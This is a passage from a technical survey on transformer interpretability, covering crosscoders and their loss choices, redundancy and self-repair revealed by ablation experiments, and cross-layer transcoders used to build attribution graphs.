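where $d_i^{\,l}$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ at layer $l$. The penalty adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, which amounts to an L1 norm over layers. The alternative is the L2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_l \|d_i^{\,l}\|_2^2}$, which treats all the decoder vectors as one long vector.

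The choice between L1 and L2 affects how many layers a feature appears to span. If a feature has a decoder vector of length 1 at one layer and gains one of length 0.1 at another, the penalty rises from 1 to 1.1 under L1 but only to about 1.005 under L2, so L2 barely penalizes small contributions at extra layers. Lindsey and colleagues used L1 throughout, partly because it makes the loss comparable with that of per-layer SAEs, although they find that L2 gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features over the whole model.

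In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues studied crosscoders that cover two models instead of several layers. They found features that belong to only one model with the L1 version but not with the L2 version. In a toy model with known true features, they also found that a dictionary with too few entries favours shared features, since a shared feature reduces the error in both models. Features specific to one model then have to be active more often to get an entry, and become harder to interpret. The loss has the same form across layers, so small crosscoders may similarly favour features that span layers and blur the local ones.

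Crosscoders also differ in which layers a feature can read from. In the basic, acausal version, a feature's strength can depend on layer 17 while the feature helps reconstruct layer 3. This version works for cataloguing features but not for tracing causes, because layer 17 comes after layer 3.

| Variant | Each feature reads | Each feature rebuilds or predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all covered layers | all covered layers |
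| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and later ones |
| Strictly causal | the stream at one point | only outputs that the model computes after that point |

The meaning of "causal" varies somewhat between works. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls any crosscoder causal if it predicts later layers from earlier ones, and Barez and colleagues allow a causal crosscoder to read several layers as long as none comes after the layer it reconstructs. The best-known strictly causal design is the cross-layer transcoder, which predicts MLP outputs. Strictly causal designs can't capture what attention computes, and one workaround is to hold the attention patterns fixed.

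Causal crosscoders can make circuits much smaller. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two features are present over five consecutive layers, and the MLPs of the third and fourth layers combine them into a third feature, which then persists. Per-layer SAEs need 13 dictionary entries, with five for each of the two original features and three for the new one. An ideal crosscoder needs three, joined by a simple causal graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the crosscoder's description may differ from the model's own causal process. In the extreme case, known as depth collapse, a multi-step computation appears as a shallow one.

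Published crosscoders often cover only a few layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released weakly causal crosscoders for five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They cite features shared by several layers as one motivation. Each crosscoder covers four layers, at roughly 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the model's depth. For the largest model these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. Such a crosscoder can show that a feature present at layer 31 is still present at layer 40. But if layers 33 and 34 computed a feature together, it would first appear at layer 40, and the crosscoder would not show how many layers had built it.

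### The 18-layer experiment

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They scaled the activations so that each layer counted about equally, used the same sparsity coefficient for both methods, and chose the best dictionary size for each compute budget. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. It represented structure that repeats across layers only once, which left more features for other structure.

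This comparison favours the crosscoder, because each of its features has 18 encoder vectors and 18 decoder vectors, while an SAE feature has one of each. It is fairer to compare them by training compute. Training a crosscoder with 10,000 features takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with 10,000 features each. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

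The crosscoder did far better on another measure, the number of features needed to describe the whole model on a token. A feature that persists through all 18 layers counts 18 times in the SAEs and once in the crosscoder. Someone could also merge the SAE features after training, for instance by clustering those with similar activations, but Lindsey and colleagues expect differences between training runs to make this difficult.

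These results show that layers share a lot of structure, but not that they compute features together. The same advantage would appear if each feature came from a single layer and then stayed in the residual stream. A crosscoder trained on the stream can't easily distinguish this persistence from joint computation, but one trained on MLP outputs would at least show which layers write a feature.

Lindsey and colleagues also plotted the lengths of the decoder vectors for 50 randomly chosen features. For most features, the vectors are longest at one layer and get shorter in the layers before and after it. Some shorten suddenly, but many do so gradually and keep a substantial length across most or all layers. Cross-layer superposition would produce this gradual pattern, but so would amplification, and Lindsey and colleagues say that distinguishing the two would ideally require analyzing the circuits.

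A feature's decoder vectors also drift in direction across layers. They are much more similar than chance would predict, but they change substantially even where the feature stays strong. The amount of drift varies by feature. One feature's direction hardly changes while the feature is strong, but another feature lasts through the whole model while its direction changes rapidly. This supports Lawson and colleagues, who attributed the short-lived features in their shared dictionary to drift.

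Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder whose features read the residual stream before an MLP and reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. The features fell into three clear groups: those found only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. Features found only in the output were often more abstract than their inputs. For example, one is active on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", while each of its input features responds to one such word in particular contexts.

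Features present on both sides had, on average, only weakly similar directions before and after. This is probably because MLPs copy many features onto new directions without otherwise changing them. Such copying complicates the direction check described above. If layer 11 copied the finished legal feature from one direction to another, the two writes would point in different directions and the cut would remove layer 11's write, exactly as in a multi-step circuit. A further check is to hold layer 10's write fixed, change something else in the input, such as the word itself, and see whether layer 11's output changes. It would change if layer 11 combined two pieces of information, but not if it only copied the feature.

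### Local windows

If most features spanned only two or three neighbouring layers, a crosscoder could save compute by giving each feature a short window of layers. Lindsey and colleagues tried every window size from one layer (which amounts to per-layer SAEs) to all 18. The loss changed roughly linearly with window size, and no size offered an especially good trade-off. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller one that covered all layers and used the same compute. This is consistent with the decoder profiles, in which some features are local and many extend much further. The experiment doesn't show whether the long spans come from joint computation, since a feature that merely persists across layers also benefits from a wide window.

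To reach the same loss, weakly causal crosscoders needed slightly more compute than per-layer SAEs and slightly less than the acausal crosscoder. They also needed three to four times as many features as the acausal crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues expected a faster implementation, which skips the decoder vectors of inactive features, to reduce the compute that weakly causal crosscoders need, perhaps to less than the SAEs need. They presented all of these results as preliminary.

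### Norm coherence and functional coherence

The decoder profiles suggest that many crosscoder features span several layers, but a long decoder vector at a layer doesn't mean that the crosscoder uses that layer to detect the feature. Demou and colleagues measure the two things separately. Norm coherence uses the lengths of the decoder vectors, and functional coherence uses the effect of hiding one layer from the crosscoder:

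$$c_i^{\,\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{\sum_l \|d_i^{\,l}\|}{\max_l \|d_i^{\,l}\|}, \qquad c_i^{\,\mathrm{func}} = \frac{\sum_l S_i^l}{\max_l S_i^l}, \qquad S_i^l = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{z_i(h) - z_i(M_l h)}{z_i(h)}\right|\right]$$

Here $M_l$ replaces the activations of layer $l$ with zeros before the crosscoder reads them, so $S_i^l$ is the average relative change in the feature's strength when layer $l$ is missing. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator. Both measures run from 1, when everything depends on one layer, to the number of layers, when all layers matter equally.

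Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. Average norm coherence was above 7 out of 8, but average functional coherence was only about 2. The crosscoders write their features at nearly every layer but detect them mostly from one or two. A functional coherence of 2 can also come from layers of unequal importance, for example when hiding one layer changes a feature's strength by 90%, hiding another changes it by 30%, and hiding any one of the other six changes it by 10%.

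The result makes decoder lengths weaker evidence that a crosscoder has found a real multi-layer feature. It is less relevant to whether the model computes features jointly, because the masking hides layers from the crosscoder but doesn't change the model's computation. Suppose layers 10 and 11 compute the legal feature together and it then stays in the residual stream. A crosscoder can read the complete feature from layer 14 alone, so the functional coherence would be 1 even though two layers computed it. Conversely, a feature computed by a single layer would score 8 if the crosscoder read it equally from eight later layers.

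Demou and colleagues control sparsity by keeping an average of 64 features active per token, and they don't penalize the length of decoder vectors. Lindsey and colleagues instead use an L1 penalty that grows with every extra layer, so the nearly even decoder lengths might not appear under it.

### Two changes to the crosscoder

Demou and colleagues attribute low functional coherence to two properties of the standard crosscoder, both of which their *fmxcoders* change. The standard crosscoder has separate weights for every layer, so nothing links a feature's directions in different layers, and its reconstruction loss doesn't penalise a feature for depending on a single layer.

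The first change, tensor factorisation, makes the layers share weights. The encoder weight for activation dimension $j$, feature $i$ and layer $l$ becomes

$$E_{j,i,l} = \mathrm{Tr}(A_j\, B_i\, C_l)$$

where $A_j$, $B_i$ and $C_l$ are matrices for the dimension, the feature and the layer, and the trace (Tr) is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. The decoder has the same form. In Gemma 2 2B, $C_l$ has only 384 entries, so only 384 of the encoder's weights are specific to each layer. In a standard crosscoder, about 38 million are. The factorised crosscoder has about as many weights in total, but nearly all of them serve every layer. This may suit transformers well, because much of the change in feature directions between layers is common to the whole stream, as Oskin's rotation results suggest.

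The second change is layer masking. On each training token, the procedure hides each layer from the encoder with 5% probability, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight. At least one layer is hidden on about a third of tokens. A feature that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is hidden, so training favours features that read several.

Demou and colleagues compared the dictionaries by their reconstruction error and by how well single features identify the right class in six text-classification tasks, such as recognising a news topic or a programming language. The table lists the mean squared error, then the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

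| Model | Per-layer SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.53 / 65.7 | 0.64 / 67.6 | 0.32 / 78.3 | 0.33 / 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 / 65.0 | 0.05 / 47.4 | 0.03 / 74.3 | 0.03 / 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.22 / 64.6 | 0.31 / 47.0 | 0.22 / 78.4 | 0.23 / 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.58 / 64.8 | 3.29 / 51.2 | 2.03 / 81.9 | 2.07 / 73.0 |

Most of the gains come from factorisation, which reduces the standard crosscoder's error by roughly a third to a half. The factorised crosscoder beats the SAEs on F1 in every model, though the SAEs have lower error on Gemma. The standard crosscoder performs poorly in the three larger models but scores slightly higher than the SAEs on GPT-2 small.

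Factorisation alone leaves functional coherence at about 2, and masking alone doesn't raise it either, but together they roughly double it. However, masking lowers F1 by 5 to 9 points, so the crosscoders that depend on more layers do worse on the classification tasks than the factorised ones without masking. In further tests on Pythia-410M, higher masking rates raised coherence and lowered F1, and no setting was best on both. The improvement in F1 therefore comes from sharing weights between layers, not from making features depend on more of them.

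Demou and colleagues have other evidence that coherent features are more meaningful. In selected examples from a factorised and masked crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, features for US states and cities (6.9) and for verbs of advocacy (7.1) have high functional coherence, while detectors of digits and closing brackets score 1.0. They also asked a language model, GPT-4o mini, to judge features by the tokens that activate them most. It judged 128 to 405 features per model to be semantic in standard crosscoders, and 1,195 to 3,319 in factorised and masked ones. The test left out factorised crosscoders without masking, so it is unclear whether the increase comes from higher coherence or from better reconstruction. Demou and colleagues caution that the judge is not always reliable at telling which features are semantic.

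The experiments are limited and use smaller models than those cross-layer tools are meant for. They cover eight middle layers of models with at most 26 layers, and use one dictionary size, one sparsity level and one training run per variant. Demou and colleagues did not test whole networks or separate MLP outputs, where it would be easier to see several layers writing jointly.

### Capacity across layers

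The number of features that a group of layers could hold together is also unknown. Mathematical limits exist on how many features a single activation vector of a given width can hold, but in their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues found no published capacity bound for superposition across layers.

Adding up the widths of the layers doesn't give a useful bound on multi-layer features. Two successive stream vectors in Gemma 2 2B, each with 2,304 dimensions, contain 4,608 numbers, but the later vector is mostly a copy of the earlier one. A crosscoder can also read both vectors at once, whereas a later block of the model reads only the current stream, so the crosscoder may recover features that the model itself can't access. Shi and colleagues conclude that a useful bound would have to specify which state is available at each point and how the layers transform it. They add that if most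 multi-layer features turn out to come from one layer and grow by amplification, the existing single-layer bounds may already describe the relevant bottlenecks.

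## Redundant pathways and self-repair

Ablating a component can have almost no effect even when the model used that component to produce its output. Another component may already carry the same information, which is parallel redundancy. Components after the ablated one may also change in ways that compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. A backup head in a later layer may write more of the missing signal, a later component that normally cancels part of the signal may cancel less of it, or the normalisation before the unembedding may divide by a smaller number and so enlarge what is left.

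### Two routes, and what ablating them shows

Suppose heads A and B both copy the information that a text is in French to the last position, and a later neuron outputs 1 if it receives at least one copy. Removing either head alone leaves the output at 1, because the other head's copy is still there, but removing both lowers it to 0. Someone who ablated one head at a time would conclude that neither matters.

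Now suppose the neuron needs both heads, because A copies the language and B copies the topic. Ablating either head then removes the whole output, so the two single effects add up to twice the effect of ablating both.

| | Either route suffices | Both routes needed | Routes simply add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Loss from removing B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
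| Joint loss minus the sum of single losses | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gain from restoring A after removing both | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley share of each route | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value is a component's effect averaged over every order in which the components could be removed. If either of two routes suffices, removing route A lowers performance by 0 when A is removed first and by 1 when it is removed second, for an average of one half. If both routes are needed, the drops are 1 and 0, with the same average. The Shapley value therefore divides credit fairly but doesn't distinguish redundancy from joint necessity. Comparing the drop from removing both routes with the sum of the drops from removing each alone distinguishes the two cases.

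The example depends on the neuron. If two heads each added 0.5 directly to a logit, removing either one would lower the logit by 0.5. Parallel redundancy hides a component completely only if a later step saturates, meaning that it gives the same output for one copy as for two.

The row on restoring A describes denoising, which puts normal activations into a corrupted run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes this from noising, which puts corrupted activations into a normal run. Noising finds both routes when both are needed and misses them when either is enough, and denoising does the reverse. Most automatic methods for finding circuits rely on noising, according to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), so they can't fully recover redundant routes.

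There are too many combinations of components to solve the problem by testing every joint ablation. With $n$ components there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets. Computing an exact Shapley value requires evaluating every set.

### Deleting layers from image classifiers

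In 2016, Veit and colleagues demonstrated redundancy in residual networks by deleting blocks from a trained 54-block image classifier. Deleting any single block made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. In a 15-layer network without residual connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance.

"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" explains why a residual network can tolerate losing a block by counting the routes through the network. With 54 blocks there are $2^{54}$ routes, and deleting one block closes half of them, whereas a conventional network has only one route, which any deletion breaks. After ten deletions, $2^{44}$ routes are left, about one in a thousand, but the error was still only around 0.2 on a ten-class task where guessing gives 0.9. Error rose smoothly as the number of deleted blocks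 grew, so the paper compares the network to an ensemble, a collection of models that make a prediction together.

The comparison is useful, although most of the routes it counts contribute almost nothing. The deletions also don't show whether the remaining blocks changed their outputs. Later studies of language models measured this directly.

### Backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues found backup heads in 2022 when they mapped how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and performance is usually measured by the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John". Three name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, and eight backup heads do more of this copying when the name movers are removed.

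Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how backup heads take over when the name movers are ablated. Ablating all three name movers lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

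They also ablated the name movers while freezing the backup heads at their normal outputs. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so the backup heads account for part of the repair. But their direct contribution had risen by 1.11, about twice as much, so other components probably made up some of the difference.

Despite their name, the backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their contribution grew gradually as Gong and colleagues removed more name movers.

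### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model with 32 layers. They gave it factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. Then they measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's original top answer. In one example, replacing layer 18's attention output made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed.

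Late MLPs changed too. In the intact model, many of them lower the logit of the most likely token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When an attention layer contributes less to that token, these MLPs subtract less. Over 1,209 prompts, the two effects together restored about 70% of the logit lost to ablations in the middle layers. For ablations of layer 23, the response explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes, and nearly all of it came from the MLPs.

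It matters whether erasure or self-repair is at work, because ablation can give the same result for both. Suppose the output is $y = x + f(x)$, and $x$ normally has the value $u$. With pure erasure, $f(x) = -x$, so the output is always 0. With perfect self-repair, $f(x)$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ when $x$ is set to 0, so the output is $u$ in both cases. Ablating $x$ changes nothing under either effect, even though $x$ supplies the whole output of the intact model under self-repair and none of it under erasure.

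Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favour networks that tolerate damage, but they didn't test this.

### Repair through normalisation

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied ordinary text instead of one task, and single heads instead of whole layers. It defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

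*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that, for many late heads in several model families, later components made up for only part of an ablated head's effect, and the amount varied widely between tokens. For the same head, the repair could be close to zero on one token and larger than the original effect on another. The paper concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

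They attribute possibly 30% of the repair to the final normalisation. Let $S$ be the divisor in the normal run and $S'$ the divisor after the ablation. For a head with nothing after it except this normalisation, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation shrinks the stream so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is $0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. No later component has recomputed anything. The division has merely enlarged all the other contributions by 2%.

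This explains why the type of ablation matters. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where it mattered most. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the logit that the head had been supporting.

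### Counterweights that are always active

Ablating a component gives only two measurements, one with it and one without it. These aren't enough to tell whether a later component switches on after damage or always responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the damage continuously in four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged statements as true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

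They set these core neurons to a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the neurons have their normal values, at 0 they carry no information about whether the statement is true, and at −1 they have the values from a matched statement with the opposite answer. They then measured the contribution of each later component $r$ and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

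A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, because it adds more to the correct verdict as the core neurons add less. If a component instead switched on after damage, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise.

Of 81 components that the core could reach, 68 had reliably nonzero slopes, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. This agrees with the gradual handover that Gong and colleagues observed.

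The evidence favours the view that backups respond continuously to the core signal rather than switching on when it fails, at least on these tasks. It doesn't show that every backup works this way, because Ahmad and colleagues selected their 81 components for writing words related to truth or falsity, and three of the ten GPT-2 heads didn't fit the pattern. The response also levels off when the core signal is pushed far past its opposite value. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, compared with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda suggest, but the two studies measured different components on different text.

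### Repair in larger models

Self-repair seems to weaken as models grow, at least on the IOI task. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name and divided what followed into separate amounts:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution of the ablated heads and $H$ is the loss that reaches the output. $R$ is the repair from copy-suppression heads. These heads normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict, and they subtract less once retrieval weakens. $B$ is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL led to a total repair of 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from copy suppression, 0.51 from the other components and 0.14 from normalisation.

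They then compared six Pythia models after ablations of similar size. In separate runs, they froze the main backup heads, alone or together with the copy-suppression heads, at their normal outputs. The repaired share in the table is calculated from their values for $D$ and $H$.

| Pythia model | Removed ($D$) | Loss at output ($H$) | Repaired share | $H$, backups frozen | $H$, both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
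| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smallest models repair more than they lose. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, at least half of the loss reaches the output. One reason is that the small models normally suppress the correct name more (about 1.1 logits in the 410M model against 0.2 in the 12B model), so they have more suppression to release.

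The larger models still have backup heads. In the 12B model, the other attention heads contribute a net repair of only 0.07, but freezing the main responders causes a loss of 0.30. Gupta and colleagues needed 34 heads to cover 90% of the positive response in this model and only one in the 1B model. They suggest that positive and negative changes in many heads may partly cancel, but haven't tested this. Later layers may therefore have responded to an ablation even when the net repair in a big model is small. The trend comes from one task, and 12 billion parameters is small compared with current frontier models.

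Redundancy also varies between models of similar size. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models given an image that contradicts what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed the answer in many cases, and in 85.5% of those cases, ablating any one of them alone did not. In PaliGemma 3B this share was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60% of the group's effect. These percentages overstate redundancy because they count only changed answers. Each single ablation still moved the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so heads that each contribute part of the effect can look redundant.

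### Ablating single features in a cross-layer transcoder

Redundancy also affects dictionary features. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) looked for the few features that matter for a task in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features each read at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. One of their methods replaced features one at a time and ranked them by the effect. Thousands of features are active on a prompt, but on average only about 185 had a non-zero effect in Gemma 2 2B and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B.

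Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy and compensation among the features. Some of the zeros must have a simpler cause, because many active features are irrelevant to the task: it took about 4,000 randomly selected features to match the 100 best. Exact zeros are also a little suspicious, since a feature normally has at least a slight effect on the logits. Rounding or a cutoff in the search could have removed small effects.

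The remaining features all had ablation scores of zero, so the ablation method chose at random beyond about 200 features. Ranking by gradients avoids this by multiplying the change in a feature's strength between a normal and a corrupted prompt by the feature's decoder vectors and by the gradient of the output. This gives nearly every feature a nonzero score from one backward pass. The table shows the average KL divergence on the IOI task between the original model's predictions and those of the replacement model with only the selected features (lower is better).

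| Model and ranking | 50 features | 100 features | 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ablation | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B, gradient | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ablation | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, gradient | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

Ablation does slightly better than the gradient ranking for the top 50 features, where single effects are large enough to measure. After that it hardly improves, while the gradient ranking keeps finding useful features. Some features with no measurable effect of their own must therefore matter in combination. Gradients don't solve redundancy in general, though. In the French text example, a small change to either copy leaves the neuron's output at 1, so the gradient is also zero.

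Chen and colleagues also tested pairs of features near the cutoff and promoted those whose combined effect on restoring the output exceeded the sum of their separate effects. This improved the smallest selections, from 0.91 to 0.82 for 50 features in Gemma. The method favours features that depend on each other and gives no bonus to redundant ones. For example, a feature for the name "Jacob" and one for words starting with "J" restored less together than the sum of their separate effects, as expected if they carry overlapping information.

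### Measuring a component that has substitutes

Group ablation removes all the suspected substitutes at once, which requires knowing the group in advance. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) derives groups of heads from the weights alone, then ablates whole groups in six models by replacing them with averages instead of zeros. Ablating large groups can mislead, because removing enough of a model breaks almost any behaviour, even one the group was not responsible for.

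Gong and colleagues start from a known set of components, such as the three name movers, and measure how much removing it increases the effect of ablating each other head. For GPT-2 small, this takes two runs for each of the 141 remaining heads plus two reference runs, instead of one run for every possible set. The increase reflects all interactions between the head and the removed set, including those that involve several removed components at once.

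The ranking's score is the probability that a known backup head ranks above another head, where 0.5 is chance. It reached 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examines only the intact model. Removing three different heads that did similar damage gave 0.40, so the method depends on starting with the right components to remove. Its advantage is also smaller outside this well-studied circuit. Across four kinds of head, its ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with separately measured repair.

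Path patching cuts a single connection. Gupta and colleagues, for example, removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads, so every other component still received it. This can show which later heads respond to the missing output. The method assumes the researcher has chosen the relevant connections. Like single ablation, it shows no effect when it cuts only one of two sufficient connections. It can also put the later heads in unusual states, as other ablations can.

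Freezing later components at their normal outputs prevents self-repair. Freezing everything after the ablated component, including the normalisation, isolates its direct effect. The assumption that changes in later components are an artefact of the ablation is often wrong. For example, freezing would make the first head of an induction circuit look useless. Freezing can also cause the opposite error, because later components that normally offset part of the ablated component's output keep subtracting at full strength after that output is gone. This helps explain why the loss in the three largest Pythia models exceeded the amount that Gupta and colleagues had removed.

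## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent a feature once where per-layer dictionaries would repeat it in every layer or split it between layers. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They used the CLTs to draw attribution graphs, which map how a model reaches one output on one prompt.

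### Encoder and decoders

A CLT has a set of features for every layer that has an MLP. The features of layer $\ell$ read $h_\ell$, the vector that enters that layer's MLP:

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(E_\ell\, h_\ell), \qquad \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each row of $E_\ell$ is one feature's encoder vector, and $\theta$ is the activation threshold. Matches below $\theta$, which interference often produces, count as zero, while matches above it keep their full strength.

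The prediction for the output $m_\ell$ of layer $\ell$'s MLP adds up contributions from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

$$\hat m_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} D_{k \to \ell}\, z_k$$

The matrix $D_{k \to \ell}$ contains the decoder vectors that layer $k$'s features use to write to layer $\ell$. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) compares this formula with the one for a per-layer transcoder (PLT), which has only the term $k = \ell$. The 18-layer model has no MLP in layer 0, so its CLT has 17 layers and needs 153 decoder matrices, while PLTs would need 17. This is why training CLTs takes so many computing resources.

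Suppose layers 10 and 11 each write half of the feature for the legal sense of "party". A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent this with one feature in layer 10 that has a decoder vector for each of the two layers. This works if the input to layer 10's MLP already contains all the information that both layers use. If layer 11's attention block brings in some of that information from another token, no feature in layer 10 can detect it, and the CLT needs another feature in layer 11.

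### The training objective

Training minimises a reconstruction error, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat m_\ell - m_\ell\|_2^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, \|d_{\ell,i}\|\, z_{\ell,i}\big)$$

Here $d_{\ell,i}$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$, so its length is the L2 norm across all of them. Without this length in the penalty, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the decoder vectors. The tanh function rises almost linearly at first and then levels off at 1, so the penalty on strongly active features is close to a count of them. The constant $c$ sets how soon the function levels off.

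This penalty strongly favours features that span layers. Suppose ten layers each need the same write, and $c\,\|d\|\,z$ equals 1 for each of them. Ten separate features have a total penalty of $10 \tanh(1) \approx 7.6$. One feature with ten equal decoder vectors has a concatenated length $\sqrt{10}$ times as large, so its penalty is $\tanh(\sqrt{10}) \approx 1.0$. The reduction is the same for joint computation and amplification, so a CLT feature that writes to many layers doesn't show which of the two the model uses.

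Some features stop activating early in training and never recover, because an inactive feature receives little or no gradient. To reactivate these dead features, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) adds a third term to the objective that grows with how far a feature's input falls below a threshold.

### The replacement model

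The replacement model uses the CLT's predictions in place of every MLP output. Its attention blocks run as usual and compute their own attention patterns. The CLT is trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model each layer's input contains the errors of earlier predictions, and these errors can compound.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the two matched on 50% of a varied set of prompts resembling pretraining text. The set contains only tokens that the original model predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy tokens, such as the end of a familiar phrase, which would raise the score without testing much. The 50% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary text, where easy tokens would probably raise the agreement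 and tokens on which the original model is unsure and wrong would probably lower it.

The score improved with dictionary size and was higher for CLTs than for PLTs. But a model that predicts a different token half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output, so the graphs use a corrected version of the model.

### The local replacement model

The local replacement model applies to one prompt only. To build it, the researcher runs the original model on the prompt and records three things: the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors, and the difference between each MLP output and the CLT's prediction of it,

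$$e_\ell = m_\ell - \hat m_\ell$$

at every layer and token position. The local replacement model uses the recorded patterns and divisors as constants and adds each $e_\ell$ back to the prediction. Every activation and every logit then equals the original model's value exactly.

This exact match is not evidence that the CLT is good, because adding back the errors would produce the same match for a dictionary of random directions, with the error terms carrying nearly all the content. To judge the dictionary, researchers can measure how much of the computation runs through features instead of errors, and test whether the local replacement model responds to changes as the original does. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. In their tests, the two models' responses to a change agreed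 fairly well one layer later and less well with every further layer.

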